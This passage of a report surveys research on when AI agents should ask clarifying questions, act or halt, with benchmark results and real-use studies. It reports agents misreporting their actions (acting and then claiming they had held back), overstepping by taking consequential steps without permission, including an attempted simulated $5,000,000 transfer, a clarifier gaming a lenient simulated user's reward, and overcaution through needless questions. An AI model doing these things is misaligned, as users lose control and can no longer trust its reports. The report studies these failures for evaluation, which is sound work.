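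The bonus got the model to ask. Without it, the model's attempts to ask also failed about twice as often. Sometimes the model wrote a question and then made up the user's reply instead of waiting for one. But the bonus requires every training question to be labeled as ambiguous or not, and nobody has such labels for most real commands.

The full method still asks too often. It seeks clarification on 87.3 per cent of ambiguous questions and 26.0 per cent of clear ones. Because only about 16 per cent of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, roughly six in ten of the model's clarifying questions go to users who were already clear. Rewarding information gain may contribute, because a reply that makes the correct answer 2.7 times as likely offsets the whole penalty for a needless question. With a different base model, Gemma 2 9B, the same method sought clarification on 81.3 per cent of ambiguous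 questions and only 3.1 per cent of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In this setup, the scoring model needs to stay frozen. When the model under training scored its own questions, its answer score fell to 0.607. Deng and colleagues' clarifier also scores its own questions, but its reward rose steadily during training, so the need for a frozen scorer may depend on the task.

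Li and colleagues say that CIGAsk transfers across datasets, but they retrained it on each one. They also tested the model trained on PACIFIC on two sets of general-knowledge questions without retraining it. It asked for clarification on 5.6 per cent of one set and 9.4 per cent of the other, and answered about as well as the original model. Its training had evidently not made it ask every time, but the test did not measure whether it could recognise an unfamiliar kind of ambiguity.

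### Putting a price on questions

Neither of these rewards charges anything for a useful question, however busy the user is. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a coding model under a budget, a limit on the average number of questions per task. They adjusted the price of a question after each batch of training tasks:

price ← price + 0.1 × (average questions asked − budget)

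The penalty on questions cannot fall below zero. If the model asks 0.9 questions per task against a budget of 0.5, the penalty rises by 0.04, and it keeps rising while the model exceeds the budget. The dispatcher's penalty for waiting cars works similarly, but it responds to a queue instead of a budget.

The instructions for all 417 test tasks were incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. For most budgets, the table lists two results, one from each of two training runs.

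| Budget per task | Questions asked per task | Software tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None, untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 in the better run | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.75, the trained model asked fewer questions than the untrained one and produced better code. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 made it worse than the untrained model, and budgets above 1.0 brought no further improvement. But training also improved the model's programming, so better questions don't account for all of the improvement in the code. And since every task was faulty, the test could not detect needless questions.

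This kind of budget would only partly suit the robot in the basement. It limits the average number of questions during training, so the finished agent could still send ten on a bad day. Rajput and Vogelstein also count each question separately, to stop the model from packing several into one message. But the robot should pack its questions together, because each message may need three attempts over the radio link.

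A fixed penalty for each question can also make an agent stop asking too soon. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), agents lose reward for each question they ask to find out which object a user means. A model trained on worked examples stopped at the right moment in 89.1 per cent of the cases that needed two questions and 66.7 per cent of those that needed three. A model trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement-learning method, did so in only 64.7 and 34.2 per cent. When it was wrong, it usually stopped one question short. Its total reward was nearly as high as the first model's, so a developer who looked only at total reward would have missed the early stopping.

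The right penalty for asking a question also changes from hour to hour. SGP, an earlier method that Li and colleagues compare with CIGAsk, has an adjustable cost setting that controls how readily the model asks. An operator could raise such a setting when the radio link is poor. The setting would still need to reflect the burden a question imposes at that moment, which is difficult when many agents share one person's attention.

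### Leaving the model's weights alone

Developers can also change when an agent asks without retraining the model, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did with REVOIR. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divides the job between two agents. One repairs code, and the other reads the record of the first agent's work and looks for gaps in the instructions. Edwards and Schuster tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, after removing details from the task descriptions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair completed 69.40 per cent of the repairs, while a single agent that could also ask completed 61.20 per cent.

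According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the revised paper, the model completed 54.80 per cent of tasks without asking questions and 70.40 per cent with full instructions. The pair therefore made up almost all of the loss caused by missing details. It asked questions on 68.8 per cent of the tasks. On the rest, it completed 76.9 per cent, against 77.6 per cent for an agent that could not ask, so it lost almost nothing by not asking. These figures imply that on the tasks where the pair asked, it completed 66 per cent, against about 44 per cent for the agent that could not ask.

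The two-agent system also asked earlier, with 85.2 per cent of its questions coming in the early and middle stages of the task, while the single agent left 43.9 per cent of its questions until late. A separate agent with no code to write may notice missing information sooner, but it also adds computation, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the extra computation from the benefit of dividing the work.

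The pair did not ask sparingly with every model. With Kimi K2.6, it asked questions on 87 per cent of tasks, averaging 8.71 on each, compared with 3.06 for Claude. Both versions completed 69.40 per cent of the repairs. A person working with Kimi would have had to answer more than three times as many questions for the same result.

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Gao, Kang and colleagues (2026) use a single agent that can ask a question as one of its ordinary actions. The agent finds the customs code for a product by working down a tree of more than 30,000 categories. At each branch, it rates its possible next steps, including asking a question, from 0 to 100. For some menthol cough drops, which might be medicine or sweets, asking scored 68 and the best branch scored 31. The agent asked whether the product was sold as a medicine, learned that it was a sweet, and rated the branches again.

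Gao and colleagues call this self-gated clarification, because the agent scores asking and acting on the same scale. It asks whenever asking scores at least 10, even if another action scores 72. With that threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 2.4 questions per product instead of 0.4, and found the full code for 67.0 per cent of products instead of 50.8. Telling it to ask when unsure raised the figure only to 52.0 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 1 produced 5.9 questions per product, but a smaller share of them led to a correct next step.

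The gain depended on what the person answering knew. In the main test, a simulated product owner answered the agent's questions using details from the official customs ruling, with the codes hidden. When the answers came only from the product description that the agent already had, accuracy fell to 48.2 per cent, slightly below the 49.2 per cent of an agent without the rating system. The agent still asked in much the same places. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that knowing where to ask is a separate skill from getting a good answer. But this behaviour is also a fault, because an agent should ask less when the answers are useless. It would ask the plant's operator, who has only an out-of-date drawing to consult, the same questions as someone who knew the pipes.

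### Simulated users who are too helpful

What an agent learns also depends on how the simulated user behaves. Deng and colleagues first trained their clarifier with a cooperative customer, who answered vague questions by revealing the next part of the goal. The clarifier soon learned to repeat questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" These questions earned high rewards because the customer worked out what was missing.

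They replaced this customer with a strict one, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. This stopped the clarifier from exploiting the reward. But some real people would answer a vague question, so training with the strict customer may teach an agent to avoid questions that would sometimes work.

A simulated user can also give wrong answers. Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk with a much smaller model playing the user. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, only one of the smaller model's replies matched what the user was supposed to mean. When asked which period the user meant, for example, it said "Fiscal Year 2019" when the answer was the first to the second quarter. The trained model's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification fell from 87.3 to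 46.2 per cent. Asking less often is partly a sensible response to bad answers, but the model learned to do it as a general habit. It would be better for it to learn to tell reliable users from unreliable ones.

When a somewhat larger model simulated the user, all eight replies were correct and the results were close to those with GPT-4o. Developers therefore don't need the most expensive simulator, but they do need to check the answers of the one they use. These results don't show how a trained agent would cope with a person who is tired, annoyed or away from the desk.

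### Halting, delays and lost messages

Deng and colleagues' clarifier can ask or stay silent; CIGAsk can think, ask or answer; and Rajput and Vogelstein's model can ask or submit code, but none of them can halt. Noisy ToolBench rewards a model for declining a job that its tools can't do, but it tests models rather than training them, and declining at the start is easier than stopping safely halfway through. Even if CIGAsk could halt, its reward would give it no reason to, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a missing one.

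To teach the robot when to halt, a developer would have to make a wrong action score worse than halting. With the earlier payoffs for the two valves, the robot should halt if it is less than 75 per cent sure and cannot ask. The simulated operator also has to be unavailable some of the time. If the operator always answered, asking would nearly always be better than halting, so the robot would seldom practise halting.

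These three methods also train agents with replies that always arrive, in situations that don't get worse while the agent waits. An agent trained this way has no chance to learn when to resend a question, do other work or give up. Developers could provide that chance by dropping some replies at random, delaying others and letting the simulated water rise. This could make a large difference, because losing half of the replies halved the value of a question about the valves. A robot trained only on a perfect link would therefore often ask when it should act.

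## Measuring whether agents choose well

A developer who trains an agent to ask for clarification still has to test whether it asks at the right times. Most benchmarks can't measure this because they describe the task completely and score only the result. Trinh and colleagues point out that even if the description had a gap, an agent that guessed the missing detail correctly would score the same as one that asked. A better test needs tasks with known gaps, someone to answer questions, and a score that falls when the agent asks too much or too little.

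### Removing information from a clear task

LHAW, the February 2026 benchmark by Pu and colleagues, starts with tasks that agents can already do, so a later failure is probably due to the missing information. They build the test in four steps:

1. A language model divides a task's instructions into separate pieces of information. It rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly the task would suffer without it, and again for how easily an agent could guess it. A piece that is critical and hard to guess has the highest priority for removal.
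2. The program deletes one or two pieces.
3. Agents attempt the incomplete version several times with nobody to ask, and the results show how serious the gap is.
4. A language model plays the user. It sees the original instructions, answers questions about the deleted pieces, and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else.

In the third step, a gap counts as critical if every attempt fails, benign if every attempt succeeds, and divergent if the results vary. Sometimes all the attempts fail in the same way because the deletion has created a different task. If the program deletes the ages from "find me all users between the age of 18-34", agents will list all the users and have no reason to ask anything. Pu and colleagues use another language model to spot these cases and discard them.

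Sorting gaps by results avoids arguments about whether a phrase is ambiguous. A missing file name may look serious but do no harm if the folder contains only one file. But the labels depend on the agents that made the attempts, so a gap that is critical one year may be benign the next. They also depend on luck. If agents get past a gap 30 per cent of the time, all three attempts will fail about a third of the time, and the gap will look critical.

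### What the questions achieved

Pu and colleagues report an ask rate, the share of trials in which the agent asks at least one question. They also report the gain per question, which is the percentage-point improvement in success rate divided by the number of questions. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passes. The table shows their results on 100 incomplete tasks from MCP-Atlas, the set of short jobs with software tools.

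| Model | Full instructions | Gap, no questions allowed | Gap, questions allowed | Ask rate | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% | 0.15 |

Claude Opus 4.5's fall from 100 to 47 results largely from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once, which is why all three start at 100. They then made half of the gaps critical, 30 per cent divergent and 20 per cent benign, so a score of around 50 is unsurprising. The recovery is more informative than the fall, as Opus regained 31 of the 53 lost points by asking.

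GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but Sonnet asked 186 questions while GPT-5.2 asked more than 400. If asking questions has any downside, Sonnet used them better.

Sonnet's published ask rate of 73 per cent looks too high. It asked 186 questions, averaging 1.11 in the trials where it asked any, so it asked in about 168 of its 300 trials, or 56 per cent. The published figure may be the share of tasks on which it asked in at least one of three attempts.

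Gain per question is also a poor basis for ranking agents, because it favours those that ask only when the benefit is obvious. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure in the study, 0.24, on a set of office tasks, where its ask rate was 18 per cent and it gained 4.8 points. Opus 4.5 gained 7.1 points on the same tasks, but only 0.08 per question. Which agent did better depends on how much each question burdens the user, so a fairer measure would subtract the total burden of an agent's questions from its total gain.

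### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would ask less when its prompt described the user as busy. They measured the gain in checkpoint score, which is the average share of a task's requirements that the agent met. The score was 39.3 per cent when the agent asked no questions.

| What the prompt told the agent about the user | Questions in 300 trials | Gain in checkpoint score |
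|---|---|---|
| A busy executive, whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting in a live session to answer, so it should not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, the next 62 added 0.11 each, and the 80 after that added only 0.03 each. If the burden a question places on the user is equivalent to losing less than 0.03 points, the agent should behave as it did with the waiting user. If the burden is equivalent to more than 0.11 points, it should behave as it did with the executive. Between those values, the prompt that didn't describe the user worked best.

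Sonnet clearly responded to the prompts, but this doesn't show that it can weigh the burden of interrupting someone. The prompts described the user, but they also included instructions on how to behave. Sonnet was instructed not to guess in one prompt and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details in another. A stricter test would state only how much of a burden an interruption is and leave the agent to decide how to behave. The simulated executive also answered as promptly as the simulated supervisor, so the agent never faced the delays it would expect from a busy user.

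### Penalising both errors

HiL-Bench, published in April 2026, has 150 database tasks and 150 coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues had people put three to five gaps in each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42 per cent are missing details, 36 per cent are ambiguous requests and 22 per cent are contradictions. Trinh and colleagues accepted a task only if agents almost always failed it without asking questions and at least one model could usually pass it when given all the answers.

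The main score, Ask-F1, works like the F1 measure in Matsnev's tests, but counts individual gaps instead of incomplete requests:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which resolve one gap each, with no overlap. Its recall is 80 per cent, but its precision is only 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80 per cent.

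The table gives the April results in per cent. A pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database: passed with all answers given | Database: passed when it had to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Coding: passed with all answers given | Coding: passed when it had to ask | Coding: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
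| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

The models were better at asking than their pass rates suggest, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61 per cent chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task on about 14 per cent of attempts. It would then succeed at least once in three attempts on about 36 per cent of tasks, which is close to the 39.3 per cent it passed.

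Trinh and colleagues argue that good questions and good results go together. In the database tasks, the four models rank in the same order on both measures. In the coding tasks, however, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but passed the most tasks. Three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant, which lowered its Ask-F1 but didn't stop it from finishing the work.

The benchmark's builders also determine which questions count as irrelevant. The simulated human replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match a gap on their list, so a sensible question about something they overlooked counts against the agent. Because every task has gaps, HiL-Bench can't show whether an agent would avoid asking questions when the command was complete.

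Newer models score much higher. A Scale Labs ranking from late 2026 puts Muse Wonder 1.0 first on HiL-Bench with 79.7 (margin of error about four points) and gives GPT-6 Astra 65.3 (about five points). The ranking doesn't label the scores as pass rates or Ask-F1, but 79.7 is well above the best April result on either measure. Claims from early 2026 that no model can judge when to ask are therefore out of date, at least for gaps like these with a human who answers immediately.

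### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, tests agents on complete commands as well as faulty ones. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and abstain from the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. Abstaining means openly refusing or asking for clarification instead of taking the critical step. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chooses at random scores at most 25 per cent on average.

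In results from July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 17 models, with 59.5 per cent of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 per cent. Gemini succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks it should have done and 65.4 per cent of those it should have left alone, while Claude's rates were 76.5 and 79.0 per cent. Gemini would therefore suit work where mistakes are easy to undo, and Claude would suit work where they are hard to undo. The paired score can't guide that choice because it counts both kinds of error equally.

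Averaged over all the models, agents succeeded on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done and correctly abstained from 59.1 per cent of those they should have left alone. A model's skill at one hardly predicted its skill at the other. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at abstaining, whereas newer Claude and Gemini models got more pairs right because they abstained better.

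One of the benchmark's eight categories, ambiguous actions, is the closest match to the two valves. The models averaged about 39 per cent in it. GLM-5 led with 53.3 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the overall winner, got only 33.3. But with about 30 pairs in a category and one attempt at each, a score near 39 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, so some of these differences are probably luck.

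The models were no more careful when a mistake would have effects beyond a wrong answer. They abstained correctly on 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email, and 61.8 per cent of tasks that only asked for information. This fits the tests of overstepped authority, in which agents often went beyond what the user had permitted.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the outcomes of the tasks from which agents should have abstained:

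- In 59.9 per cent, the agent openly refused or asked for clarification.
- In 19.7 per cent, it went ahead.
- In 17.8 per cent, it didn't take the critical step but never told the user that anything was wrong.
- In 2.6 per cent, it acted and then told the user that it had held back.

The last outcome is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to check for damage. In 74 per cent of the failures where the problem appeared only during the work, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the problem but carried on anyway.

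### Counting turns instead of questions

An agent can save the user time by putting several questions in one message. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measure this by counting turns of conversation. They took 750 programming problems and had GPT-4o make three faulty versions of each, by removing the goal, removing technical requirements, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user answers from a fixed list, so every agent gets the same reply to the same kind of question.

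Their combined score gives each missing requirement full credit if the agent recovers it in the first turn, and less in later turns:

score = (1 / number of missing requirements) × Σ 1 / log₂(turn + 1)

A requirement recovered in the second turn scores 0.63, one recovered in the third scores 0.5, and one the agent never recovers scores zero. The zero matters because a simple average of turns ignores requirements that the agent never asks about. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged 1.58 turns but recovered 40 per cent of the requirements. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95 per cent in an average of 1.49 turns and had the best combined score, 0.72. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64 per cent in an average of 2.40 turns and scored 0.37. It tended to ask one question at a time and identify what else it needed only after the reply. These scores date from March 2026, and the models from 2025 or earlier.

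ClarEval and LHAW treat bundled questions in opposite ways. In LHAW, a language model reviewed the questions and found a quality problem in 97 per cent of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked any. Across the models, the most common fault was combining several questions in one message, which is the best strategy in ClarEval. Which benchmark is right depends on the communication channel. Counting turns, as ClarEval does, makes sense on a slow link, such as one to Mars, where an agent should bundle its questions.

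ClarEval also shows that vague wording is harder to handle than missing information. Without clarification, GPT-4o solved 6.7 per cent of the problems with a vague term, compared with 9.8 per cent of those with no goal and 10.4 per cent of those with missing requirements. With clarification, it solved 89 per cent. LHAW's results also suggested that agents are more likely to notice missing information than vague wording.

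Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of software repairs, tests separately whether a model notices missing information, asks a useful question and makes good use of the answer, so that developers can see what to fix. The models struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones. When they did question the user about incomplete descriptions, their results improved by as much as 74 per cent over working without interaction. For example, a gain of that size would take a model from 20 repairs in a hundred to about 35. This suggests that detection was a bigger obstacle than using the answers.

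The table compares how four of the tests score an agent's choices.

| Test | Commands the agent could carry out without asking | Effect of a needless question | Effect of a wrong guess | Credit for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW | Some, where the gap is benign | Lowers the gain per question | Usually fails the task | None |
| HiL-Bench | None | Lowers precision | Lowers recall and fails the task | None |
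| AgentAbstain | Half of the tasks | Fails the pair if the agent asks instead of acting | Fails the pair | Yes, if the agent tells the user |
| ClarEval | None | None, unless it delays a useful question | Leaves a requirement unrecovered | None |

### Records of real use

Benchmarks contain far more faulty commands than ordinary work probably does, so they can't show how often agents choose badly in practice. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic looked at about 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. On the most complex goals, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Claude asked questions in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex goals and people interrupted in 7.1 per cent, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a summary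 of the study by the software company Cosmic.

When Claude stopped, the most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches, and some users would probably have been happy for Claude to choose. Only 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude's stops are therefore not good evidence that it catches most problems before a person has to step in. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

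The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how often Claude should have asked and didn't. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, which Claude could sometimes have asked for, but 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rate also depends on how people supervise. New users interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns and more experienced ones in about 9 per cent. The experienced users more often let Claude work without approving each step, so they had more reason to step in later. Claude probably didn't make more mistakes for them. Counting interruptions also misses the wrong guesses that users don't notice.

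*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) looked at user complaints. It used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 6,623 reports of agents behaving in ways their users hadn't expected. In 276 of these reports (4.2 per cent), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81 (1.2 per cent), it asked for input or permission it didn't need.

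These are shares of complaints, so they don't mean that agents act wrongly without asking on 4.2 per cent of tasks. The ratio also doesn't show that under-asking is more common than over-asking. The 73 experienced users in one survey rated needless asking among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5, and few people post about a minor annoyance. The surveyed users considered acting without asking more serious but hard to notice, so many cases probably go unreported too. If users reported one in 100 consequential steps taken without asking and one in 1,000 needless questions, the needless questions would be about three times as common.

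The survey gives reason to distrust the counts, because how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it. Participants' memory was also unreliable. When the researchers first asked the 73 participants to recall a failure, none mentioned an agent flattering or apologising to its user too much, but 13 of the 16 who later considered an example of this had experienced it.

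Anthropic knows how many turns there were but not which questions were worth asking. Mittal and colleagues identified the behaviour users objected to, without establishing how many tasks went well. To better estimate how often its agent asks unnecessary questions, a company could have the agent privately record a best guess before each one. If the guess matched the user's answer 99% of the time for some kind of low-risk question, the agent could stop asking it. To find missed questions, the company could randomly sample turns in which the agent didn't ask and show users the assumptions the agent had made.

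### A test with a bad connection

None of the benchmarks covers the conditions that make the choice hardest. The simulated users in LHAW and HiL-Bench answer immediately, and their answers are meant to be correct. ClarEval's user sometimes gives only part of an answer but always replies. In AgentAbstain, a request for clarification ends the task, so nobody answers it. In the experiment on the timing of answers, information arrived late, but the agents couldn't decide whether to wait for it.

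The tests also don't measure how much harm a mistake does. In AgentAbstain, three models tried to send $5,000,000 from a simulated bank account when they should have abstained, and the transfers failed only because the balance was too low. Each attempt counted as one failure, the same as a report based on the wrong file.

AgentAbstain is the only one of the four that gives credit for halting, but it gives the same credit for asking. Its scores therefore don't show whether an agent chooses correctly between asking and halting, which matters most when the link is down.

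A test that covered these conditions could reuse LHAW's method of removing information and AgentAbstain's method of pairing clear commands with faulty ones. It would run each task several times over different connections. It would delay and drop some replies, as a developer could in training, and make others wrong. The agent would know in advance the payoffs for success, a mistake and sending a message, but would have to learn how reliable the connection was from the replies it got. Its score would be its average payoff.

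The table shows how three simple policies would do with the two valves. Except where noted, the robot is 80 per cent sure of the left valve and the payoffs are the usual 10 and −30. Each question subtracts 1 from the payoff.

| Situation | Act on the guess | Ask, follow any answer, and guess if none comes | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command names the valve | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Answers are prompt and correct | 2 | 9 | 0 |
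| Half of the questions get no answer | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The operator is wrong one time in ten | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| An answer takes ten minutes, and each minute costs 1 | 2 | −1 | −10 |
| The link is closed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The link is closed, and the wrong valve loses 300 | −52 | −53 | 0 |

In the fifth row, halting costs 10 because the water rises for the same ten minutes. Each policy is best in at least one row, so no single policy does well throughout. An agent that chose the best policy in every row would average 4.7.

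The average alone would be misleading, though, because the last row outweighs all the others. A robot that always halts never closes a valve, yet its average of −1.4 beats always guessing (−4.6) and always asking (−3.6). The test should therefore report each situation separately, so a developer can see whether a low score comes from many needless questions or one disastrous guess.

An agent should get credit for halting only if it leaves things in a safe state and prepares a message for the operator to receive when the link returns. Otherwise it could get the credit by crashing. A smaller set of runs should use real operators to check that the simulated delays and mistakes resemble those of people who get tired, misread questions and take breaks.
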